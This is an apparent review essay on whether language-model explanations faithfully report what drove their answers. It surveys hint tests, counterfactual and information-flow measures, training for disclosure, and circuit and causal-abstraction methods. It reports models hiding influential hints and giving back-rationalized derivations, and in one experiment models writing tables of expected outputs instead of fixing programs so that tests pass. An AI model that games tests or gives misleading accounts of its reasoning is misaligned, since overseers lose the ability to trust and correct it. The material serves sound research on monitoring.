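Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. Surprisingly, the oldest model, GPT-3.5, did best on both sets, but the uncertainty is large. On the bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

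One of the bias questions describes two men helping with a bake sale. The low-income man wants help with measuring, and the rich man checks the oven temperature again. The question asks who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options. The effects and citation rates for the two GPT models were as follows.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: citation rate | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: citation rate |
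|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question was −0.34 because its explanations always cited a concept with almost no effect and never cited the one with the largest effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72. Its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, its second-largest influence, but this lowered its score only a little because they always cited the largest.

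Both models almost always chose "undetermined", and their explanations gave the ambiguity of the men's actions as the reason. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who was asking for help. The actions were still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth had apparently made the models refuse to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. When they instead swapped the men's wealth, making the man asking for help the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent.

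These findings include directions and conditions, which the correlation discards. Matton and colleagues had to look at how the answers changed under each intervention to find them. They also note that GPT-3.5 had the best overall score but more often hid social bias, which may do more harm than hiding a safety measure. A lower score therefore does not always mean a worse kind of unfaithfulness.

Claude's explanations showed a similar pattern of omission on a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Matton and colleagues take omitting a concept to imply that it had no influence. Critics of this view reply that an omission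 is not a false statement.

### The hint test

Experimenters can add an influence to a question, rather than search for hidden ones, and check whether the model reports following it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this hint test to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Turpin and colleagues also wrote the version of the bias questions that Matton and colleagues later used, adding weak evidence about each person to see whether models would use it to justify a biased choice.

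In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that omitted a hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

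Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints attributed this answer to, for example, a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, or unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The score is the share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

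The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, far higher than in the earlier study, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged the unauthorized answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the new criterion for acknowledgement was broader. A rate from one hint test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model discloses its influences in general.

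The criterion made a great difference for the professor hint. Young used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In the first, any keyword match counted as acknowledgment, and only the remaining cases went to a panel of language models. In the second, a single language model judged whether the answer depended on the hint in the written reasoning. The acknowledgment rate for the professor hint was 97.3% with the first method and 53.9% with the second. Many chains apparently mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. "The professor thinks it is B" describes the prompt, and becomes a factor claim only if the model adds that this affected its choice.

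How often responses mention the hint also depends on which text the researcher checks. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of influenced responses mentioned it in the reasoning, but only 28.6% did so in the final text. Young concludes that models recognize the influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, because a short final answer may not contain an explanation. Still, a user who sees only the final text would usually not learn about the hint.

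*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of cue on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions. When the correct answer in the worked examples was always B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases, so this cue no longer had much influence to disclose, at least on these questions. But when the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. A keyword search found that Claude acknowledged the wrong hints in 51 of 100 cases, and found no acknowledgements from ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged it.

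A hint test gives good evidence that a particular factor affected an answer and that the explanation left it out. It gives much weaker evidence that an explanation that mentions the hint is faithful, because the test doesn't check the rest of the explanation. The usual score also counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that cited the hint every time, even when it made no difference, would score 100%. A correlation between the hint's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation would penalize such a model.

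### Dependence on the written reasoning

Other researchers apply the same idea to the text of the explanation and hold that a chain of thought is faithful if the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues measure this dependence by truncating the chain of thought or inserting mistakes into it.

An explanation can track the influences on an answer without influencing the answer itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a correlational test like that of Siegel and colleagues to models that answer questions about images. On one dataset, explanations that the models wrote after answering averaged 0.303, compared with 0.200 for reasoning they wrote before answering. On another, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129. The later explanations scored higher for every model on both datasets, so they tracked the influences on the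 answer more closely. But because they came after the answer, they would fail any test that required them to influence it.

Researchers sometimes measure the influence of one thing and report it as the influence of another. Afolabi and colleagues set out to test whether steps of reasoning caused the models' answers. They asked the models for up to five steps, each with a short supporting quotation from the question. For each step, they blanked out the quotation in the question and asked the model to answer again. The answer changed for 10% to 12% of the steps, and they concluded that most steps did not drive the predictions. But because they edited the question and left the reasoning alone, they measured the influence of the evidence each step cited rather than of the step itself.

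Their example shows why the figure may be low even for evidence. A baby has light skin, silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections", and the experimenters blank out the last phrase. But "his bacterial infections" still appears in the next sentence, as the reason he has been in hospital several times. Deleting one of two mentions may change nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the infections. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound, because it misses interactions between steps.

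They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign of unfaithfulness. When ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, 31% of removals corrected it, and when the answer was right, only 5% spoiled it. But ChatGPT had answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so the removals did slightly more harm than good overall, spoiling about 4.6 answers and correcting about 2.5 on average. This agrees with the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%.

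*RFEval* does change the reasoning. For each of its 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The experimenters placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They scored only cases where the argument contradicted the model's original conclusion, since otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

Passing requires consistency as well as influence. In both the original response and the new one, the answer must follow from the reasoning, or the model must identify what was wrong with the earlier reasoning before departing from it. Across 12 models, 50.3% of cases met all the conditions. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, and fewer from a lack of influence. Many of the inconsistent responses were silent corrections, in which the model dropped the flawed argument without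 explaining why. The pass rate was 24% on programming and 28% on mathematics, where the model must correct a mistake at some point to get the right answer. It was 70% on legal questions, where several positions are defensible.

The consistency condition can reveal cases that a test of influence would miss, such as when a model's reasoning supports one answer but the model gives another. But under the influence condition, a model can be counted as unfaithful for resisting bad reasoning. Suppose a model points out the mistake in the inserted argument and then returns to its original conclusion. Its reasoning and answer both still support that conclusion, so the case is unfaithful by the benchmark's definitions, even though the model has given an open and apparently sensible account of why it rejected the argument.

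### Faithfulness as information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set a stricter standard, because an answer can depend on the reasoning and still depend on something else that the reasoning leaves out. In faithful reasoning, they argue, whatever in the prompt affects the answer should pass through the chain of thought. If $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain and $A$ the answer, they require three things:

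$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad A \text{ depends causally on } C.$$

$H(A \mid C)$ measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain. When it is low, the chain is sufficient. $I(P; A \mid C)$ measures how much information the prompt adds about the answer once the chain is known. When it is close to zero, the chain is complete. The third condition, necessity, is the requirement that the chain influence the answer.

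A chain of thought can be necessary without being complete. Suppose the answer depends on the working in the chain, but a hint in the prompt also pushes the model towards one option and does not appear in the chain. Requiring completeness therefore addresses the concern behind the hint test, but the experimenter does not need to know in advance which factor to look for.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. One measure of necessity blocks the model's access to its chain of thought and records how far the answer probabilities shift. The shift was smaller for Qwen, even though it disclosed the hint more often. Another measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in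 the chain, ranked Qwen higher, and Jia and colleagues chose to rely mainly on measures of this kind.

A comparison of two models can't establish much about either measure. Researchers would also be reasoning in a circle if they preferred a measure of influence because it agrees with disclosure, then used it as independent evidence that influence and disclosure go together.

The three conditions also don't guarantee that the stated rule is correct. Suppose the first bank's model writes: "Low debt. Steady job. Either would be enough. Approve." A reader can predict the answer from this, and seeing the application wouldn't improve the prediction. If an experimenter changes "steady job" to "no steady job", the model refuses the loan, so the answer depends on the text. The chain meets all three conditions, although the rule it states is false. A consistency check like the one in *RFEval* might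 detect that the refusal contradicts the edited reasoning, in which low debt is still enough.

### Training models to disclose influences

Researchers can train models to disclose what influences their answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert something into a question, record whether it changes the model's answer, and have the model explain its answer. The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation should mention "secretly".

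They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and scored them by the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Both models had scored near zero before training. The scores rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen when the insertions were random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 when they were opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half the insertions in the test data had changed the answer, so if the errors were evenly split, a score of 0.664 would mean that the explanation was right about the insertion in about 83% of cases.

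Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On random words, these models scored 0.537 and 0.552. (For opinions, the paper gives the same two scores as for the explanation training, which may be a mistake.) The ability to detect an influence did not carry over to explanations, in which the models often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision.

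Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, which is some evidence that the explanation training taught more than a habit of repeating a certain kind of word. But the effect is small, and Qwen did not show it. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues also recorded which insertions were influential, and they did not update the record. A trained model could therefore earn a reward for disclosing an influence that no longer affected it, and they accept that part of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions.

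The reward depends only on whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a close variant. A model that chose "to take credit" could write that "secretly" suggests a hidden motive, or that it shows how modest Jordan is, and get the same reward either way. The training doesn't reward getting the direction, the rule, or anything else about the question right. It does reward not mentioning words that had no effect, and the trained models wrote shorter explanations. Cheah and colleagues warn that these may leave out context people need to oversee a model.

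Jia and colleagues reward only the result, such as a correct answer, and change how the model learns from that reward. In their most successful method, only the chain of thought contributes directly to updates to the model's parameters. They hoped this would discourage the model from learning shortcuts that bypass the chain. In one experiment, arithmetic problems came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess and rarely mentioned it. With the modified methods, the guess appeared in the reasoning much more often. But a chain counted as mentioning the guess if it contained the guessed number, even if it didn't name the guess as a reason.

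In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and got a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to write tables of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. Three of the four modified methods made this strategy much more visible in the reasoning, but none stopped the cheating. Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without hints and then gave it wrong hints. It followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, and when it did, its reasoning at least implicitly reflected this about 90% of the time.

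Jia and colleagues also describe work by Hase and Potts (2026), who reward a model's reasoning when it helps a second model predict how the first would respond to altered inputs. This reward comes closer to Woodward's standard. The bank's first letter leads to wrong predictions about applicants who meet only one condition, so it should earn a smaller reward than a letter that stated the true rule. But two accounts that led to the same predictions would still earn the same reward, even if only one described the steps the model took.

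## The view that an explanation must describe the computation

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to describe a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. A causal abstraction is, roughly, a simplified version of the computation whose parts correspond to parts of the real one and affect one another in the same way. If two accounts of a model led to the same predictions but only one described the steps the model took, Barez and colleagues would call only that one faithful.

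Barez and colleagues worry that people will act on a wrong account of a model's computation. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the car's written reasoning reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed this would probably investigate why the car missed the cyclist, when the real fault was the misclassification. To see how many researchers rely on written reasoning in this way, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's internal computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

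### The four requirements

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. An individual step is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation would not change the model's answer.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the stated reasoning. Suppose the problem about the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres comes with a false line, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model works through Pythagoras's theorem as before, then copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the line. The earlier steps are correct, but the answer came from the prompt.

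Completeness requires the chain to include every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every internal operation. Soundness requires the steps to follow the standards of good reasoning, such as those of logic or law.

Tests of importance, such as those of Lanham and colleagues, bear most directly on relevance and dependence, but even there the results can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a model that could find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 is 144, by running a square-root procedure, or by matching the problem to similar ones. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change the answer, so they count the step as causally irrelevant. But the step may still describe one of the methods the model used before the deletion, with another method producing the answer afterward.

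Hint tests bear on completeness, but only in part, because they don't check for causes other than the hint.

A reader can check soundness from the text alone, without testing influence. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model wrongly calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using 13 without noting the correction. Following the written steps would give a perimeter of 33, not the model's 30.

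Soundness is an odd requirement for a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strict, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four requirements jointly necessary. If a model reaches its answer through a fallacy, an accurate explanation has to include the fallacy. Sound reasoning can also misdescribe how a decision was made. For example, "Low debt or a steady job is enough, this applicant has low debt, so approve" is a valid argument, but it misdescribes the rule of a bank that requires both.

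Their demand that an explanation correctly describe how the important factors relate to one another would rule out that argument. None of the four requirements states this outright, although completeness covers it if a rule counts as one of the critical causes.

### Three loan rules

Importance scores can't in general show how factors relate to one another, as an example with two yes-or-no factors demonstrates. The applicant has low debt and a steady job, written (1, 1), and the baseline has high debt and no steady job, written (0, 0). One bank requires both conditions, and another requires at least one. A third has learned from bad data to approve anyone who meets both conditions or neither.

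The table gives each bank's decisions for all four kinds of applicant. The scores are for the applicant who meets both conditions, and are listed with debt first and the job second. A deletion score is the change in the decision when one field is set to its baseline value, and a Shapley value is a field's average effect over the possible orders of revealing the fields.

| Rule | Both | Low debt only | Steady job only | Neither | Deletion scores | Shapley values |
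|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either suffices | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The two must match | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Deletion can't distinguish the bank that requires both conditions from the bank that approves applicants who meet both or neither. Both banks would reject this applicant for failing just one condition. They differ only on applicants who meet neither, and deleting one field at a time never tests that case.

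Shapley values do separate those two banks, but they give the same scores for "both required" and "either suffices". The zeros for the matching rule are also easy to misread, because the fields determine the decision completely. Starting from the baseline, revealing low debt first turns an approval into a refusal, while revealing it after the steady job turns a refusal into an approval. The Shapley value is the average of the two effects:

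$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-1) + (1-0)\big] = 0.$$

Someone with both kinds of score could work out the whole rule in this example. The deletion scores give the decisions for applicants who meet one condition, and a Shapley value then gives the decision for those who meet neither. This works only because the example has so few kinds of applicant. With ten yes-or-no fields there are 1,024 kinds, and the two methods together give only twenty scores for any one of them.

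Submitting all four applications would reveal the rule without any scores. With thirty fields, this would take more than a billion applications, so in practice researchers have to infer the rule from a sample. But even the complete table would not show which procedure the bank uses. The bank that requires both conditions might check them in turn, compare the application with stored profiles, or give one point for each condition met and approve anyone with two points.

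### Matching outputs without matching procedures

Psychologists were discussing a problem like the points system long before language models. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Paul Hoffman considered clinicians who judge patients from several pieces of information, such as test scores. A researcher can fit these judgments with an equation that multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The equation may predict the clinician's judgments well, and its weights then show how much each score counted. Hoffman argued that this does not show that the clinician multiplies and adds.

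He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, as calcite and aragonite do. Similarly, an equation can agree with a clinician's judgments but differ in structure from the thinking behind them.

We learn more when an equation fails to fit the decisions than when it fits them. No points system can reproduce the matching rule. Low debt alone would have to take an applicant below the approval threshold, and so would a steady job alone. An applicant with both would then fall even further below it. If a bank follows the matching rule, we can therefore rule out the claim that it simply adds up points. If the bank instead requires both conditions, a points system fits every decision, but we still don't know whether the model uses one.

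Researchers face the same difficulty when they look inside a network. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study circuits, which are small sets of a network's internal connections that researchers pick out as responsible for a task. One task is choosing between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers compare an input such as "The book on the table" with a contrasting one, "The books on the table". They let the circuit respond to the first input while holding all other connections at the values they had for the second. The circuit's error is

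$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|,$$

where $Q$ is the change in the model's preference for the singular verb when the input changes, first with only the circuit responding and then with the full model. The error is zero when the circuit reproduces the change exactly. (Researchers who study circuits call this measure unfaithfulness, so in their usage "faithful" means that a circuit reproduces the model's outputs.)

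For one sentence, a circuit with 31 connections had an error of 0.267, but adding more connections raised the error to about 80. Wu and colleagues attribute such extreme errors to division by a number close to zero. They also argue that agreement on a single sentence gives very little information about whether the circuit and the model use similar algorithms. The circuit could compute a very different function that happens to give the same value for that sentence, just as all three loan rules approve the applicant who meets both conditions.

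Testing many sentences helps, but Wu and colleagues treat matching outputs as only a necessary condition for two algorithms to match. They would rather compare the algorithms directly but know of no unified framework for doing so.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of claims about a model's procedure because people know the rule. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They thought it might have memorized the answer or use the method taught at school. In that method, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. You can't work out the tens digit until you know the carry.

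They instead traced two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Barez and colleagues, drawing on the technical paper by Lindsey and colleagues, report that the model used features that respond to adding "something near 36 to something near 60". A rough estimate is enough because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. If the sum is between 90 and 98 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

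The model's account, in which it carried the 1, is right about which digits matter, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit. Changing 59 to 58 would lower the answer to 94, as the account implies. As long as the model keeps adding correctly, no other change to the numbers would expose a mistake in the account either. The apparent error is the claim that a carry passed from the ones to the tens.

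Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing arithmetic. Training would then give it a correct rule and a familiar description of a procedure, but nothing would make that description match the method it uses internally.

In another case, the model's written steps reversed the order of its computation. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem it couldn't easily solve, with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the trace showed that the model had started from the hint and chosen 0.8 to arrive at 4, although the derivation presents 0.8 as a reason for the answer.

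#### Limits of the addition evidence

The evidence for the parallel paths is indirect. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, traces steps through a "replacement model", which swaps parts of the original for more interpretable components trained to approximate them. The method misses part of the computation, and a carry there wouldn't show up, so the trace is better evidence that the two paths exist than that nothing in the model carries a 1. The work is also slow. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

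Other models may add in other ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a generalized helix, a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these spirals, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. The interpretability company Goodfire describes an addition module that solves several smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Both descriptions differ from the method taught in school, which makes Claude's parallel paths less surprising, but neither matches Anthropic's account exactly.

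A single model may also use different procedures for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found that the sentence patterns they used to study verb choice in GPT-2 small fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. On a sentence about teachers and a parent, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the circuit found for a sentence about senators watching television favoured the wrong form by 0.22. If Claude's arithmetic varies as much, Claude may not use the two paths for "36 + 59" when the same sum appears in a story about apples.

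The model may also have treated the question as a request for a way to get 95 rather than for a report on its own processing. In that case, the school method would be a good answer. But a user who asked how Claude had figured out the sum would almost certainly take the reply as a report.

### Testing a procedure from the inside

To test whether a network carries a 1, researchers would have to find the supposed carry inside the network and change it. The theory of causal abstraction specifies what effect that change should have if the hypothesis is right. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables, such as the carry, and matches each variable to a location in the network. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if, whenever a variable in the small model and its counterpart in the network are changed in the same way, the two give the same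 output.

Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), test such hypotheses with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input $s$ and record its internal state at the location $L$. Then they run it on a base input $b$, replace the state at $L$ with the recorded one, and let the network finish. If $N$ is the network, $H$ the small model and $V$ the variable matched to $L$, the hypothesis predicts

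$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b).$$

The left side is the network's output after the swap, and the right side is the small model's output when $V$ is set to its value for the source input.

To test for the school method, let the base be 36 + 59 and the source be 32 + 54, where nothing carries. If the model uses this method, copying the carry from the source into the base should make it answer 85, since the last digit is still 5 but the tens are now 3 + 5. That particular wrong answer would be much stronger evidence than finding that the model makes mistakes when we delete the supposed carry, because many kinds of damage could cause mistakes.

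Anthropic reports a similar experiment with a geography question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features representing that Dallas is in Texas, then connected these to Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. We would expect this result if the model first identifies the state and then its capital, but not if it had only memorized "Austin" as the answer to the whole question.

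Interchange interventions can also distinguish between procedures that give the same decision on every loan application. Suppose Ann has a steady job but high debt, and Ben has low debt but no steady job. A bank that requires both a steady job and low debt refuses them both. If its model checks the two conditions separately, copying the result of the debt check from Ben's run into Ann's should produce an approval, because the model would now combine his low debt with her steady job. If the model instead finds the closest stored profile and decides from that alone, copying the profile matched to Ben into Ann's run should still produce a refusal.

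Barez and colleagues want researchers to extend these methods to chains of thought, but they expect difficulties. Networks spread a computation over many components, so a change meant for one variable can affect others. The most detailed methods tend to scale poorly, and most of them analyse one token at a time, whereas a step of reasoning usually spans many words. Researchers also have to decide where to look, because a swap may fail only because the variable is somewhere else. If they try enough locations, one may fit by chance, so they should confirm any match on new pairs of inputs.

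For now, Barez and colleagues see value in a weaker standard, which they call a causal chain of thought. Each written step must correspond to internal activity that measurably affects the later steps and the answer. Such a chain may not be faithful, because it can leave out other important routes to the answer, but readers at least know that the steps they see had an effect.

### Accurate steps that mislead readers

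Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation can give the steps correctly and still mislead people. They distinguish causal attribution, an account of what led to what, from social attribution, the purpose or behaviour that people read into that account. Their example is a type of network that answers a question by building a plan out of named blocks and then running it. The plan gives the exact sequence of operations, but a block may not do what its name suggests, in which case a reader would misunderstand what happened. Earlier researchers had called such plans unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to call them faithful but misaligned, because the mistake is in what people naturally take the names to mean.

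Highlighted text can mislead in a similar way. In what they call a Trojan explanation, the highlight carries information in a form no reader would expect, such as commas for one answer and full stops for another. To test whether this could happen in practice, they tried to predict a system's decisions from its highlights using only the length of the text, the number of capital letters and the counts of a few punctuation marks. On film reviews, this method predicted one system's decisions 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when they took the same counts from the full reviews. The difference is modest and, like their test with the positions of the selected words, shows only that the system could have used such signals.

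Jacovi and Goldberg change the order so that the model decides from the full text before a second component selects a highlight. The system then checks that the model reaches the same decision from the highlight alone, so a reader can correctly take the highlight as evidence for the decision. "Low debt" would pass this check by itself at a bank that accepts either condition, but the highlight would also have to include the job at a bank that requires both. Jacovi and Goldberg solve the problem partly by claiming less for the explanation, since they do not present the highlight as everything the model considered.

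*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) builds on their work by separating evidence about a model from the interpretation someone gives it. The paper holds that evidence has no inherent meaning, so only interpretations can be aligned or misaligned. On this account, Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 are not false for any of the banks they describe, but a bank makes a mistake if it tells an applicant that the scores mean each condition was half of what was needed.

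### How much detail to include

Any explanation that people can use leaves out most of what happens in a large network. If simplifying makes an explanation unfaithful, then no usable explanation is faithful, and the requirement to describe the computation seems too strict.

Cynthia Rudin accepts much of this reasoning in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it perfectly, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. She therefore recommends using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions. A bank could use "both conditions required" as its actual decision procedure, leaving no hidden computation for the letter to misdescribe. This is good advice for a rule with two conditions, but it is harder to follow with language models. Barez and colleagues note that training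 networks to have simpler internal connections tends to reduce their performance, and that making up the loss would take much larger models than is now practical.

Barez and colleagues reply to the objection by allowing explanations to simplify. They expect a chain of thought to work as an idealized causal model of the computation, which can omit internal operations but not invent steps. If Claude had replied "I added the two numbers", it would have left out both paths without saying anything false about them. "I carried the 1" adds a step that Claude didn't perform. Similarly, if the bank's model compares whole profiles, "we considered your debt and your job" leaves out the comparison, while "we checked your debt first" describes a step that never happened.

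Causal abstraction makes this distinction testable. An account that only omits detail should still make correct predictions about every step it mentions, including when someone intervenes on that step. By this standard, the school account of 36 + 59 is false if no state in the model behaves as a carry. Barez and colleagues treat the case as an omission, which would be right only if someone found a carry that was absent from the trace.

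The same test can't determine how much detail an explanation should include. "The model takes two numbers and returns their sum" is a correct causal abstraction with no intermediate steps. The account with two parallel paths may also be one, and so may a diagram of every feature in those paths. Barez and colleagues ask for the "critical" causes but give no general rule for deciding which ones are critical. For the car that mistook a cyclist for a sign, an account that went straight from the camera image to the decision not to brake might be accurate in what it included, but it would leave out the one step the engineers needed to fix.

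## The view that an accurate account need not be influential or complete

Barez and colleagues require the answer to depend on the explanation, and the explanation to include every critical cause. Critics argue that an explanation can be accurate even if its text had no effect on the answer, and that leaving out an influential factor makes an explanation incomplete, not false. The two claims rest on different evidence, and someone could accept either one and reject the other.

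### Accounts written after the decision

A letter that the bank's model writes after approving an application can't affect the decision, but it can still state the right rule. Likewise, the minutes of a meeting can be accurate without influencing the votes they record.

Jia and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be sufficient without being necessary, when its content matches the answer but didn't cause it. They still call it unfaithful, because they want people to be able to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. If the answer has to depend on the text, the model can't easily write one thing and do another. An account written afterwards lacks this safeguard but can still be accurate.

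An explanation can also be true by luck. The model might write "low debt and a steady job" because approval letters usually say that, without drawing on anything it did with this application. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that a model could pass every behavioural test without its explanation drawing on the cause of the answer. A letter that is right by luck is still accurate, but it gives us no reason to trust the next one. So the first claim seems right about what accuracy is, but its defenders need other evidence that an explanation is accurate, since they can't appeal to its influence.

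### Two sufficient reasons

Factors in the input raise a similar problem. The second bank approves anyone who meets either condition. When an applicant meets both, removing one factor at a time doesn't change the decision, so a letter gets no credit on such a test for naming either factor, even if it correctly says that either would have been enough.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments which remove one component of a neural network at a time systematically miss such causes. Redundancy is common, since engineers can often remove many of a network's connections, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. The paper concludes that these experiments probably find far fewer of the relevant components than researchers expect.

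It also discusses preemption, in which one sufficient cause acts and another would have acted if the first had not. Suppose a bank's model checks debt first and checks the job only if the debt is high. It would be accurate to tell our applicant "we approved you because of your low debt" but inaccurate to say "we relied on both." This bank makes the same decisions as one that always checks both fields and differs only in procedure. An experimenter who never disables the debt check won't discover that the job serves as a backup.

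*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of overdetermination in a small network. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1. There are four candidate accounts of which nodes matter, each with the nodes it leaves out fixed at 0. The table gives the probability that each account predicts the wrong output, first when the network runs normally and then when an experimenter sets one node to 0.

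| Account | Normal run | $A$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $A$ matters | 0 | $p$ | 0 |
| Only $B$ matters | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| Both matter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither matters | $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |

On normal runs, the first three accounts do equally well. Choosing the smallest account would discard the correct one and leave the other two tied. But interventions on single nodes distinguish them. Setting $A$ to 0 never changes the network's output, so by the usual measure $A$ has no importance. The same result refutes the account in which only $A$ matters, because that account predicts an output of 0. An intervention that has no effect can therefore still test an explanation's predictions. The letter from the second bank predicts that removing one condition will change nothing and removing both will lead to a refusal.

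### Counting redundant routes

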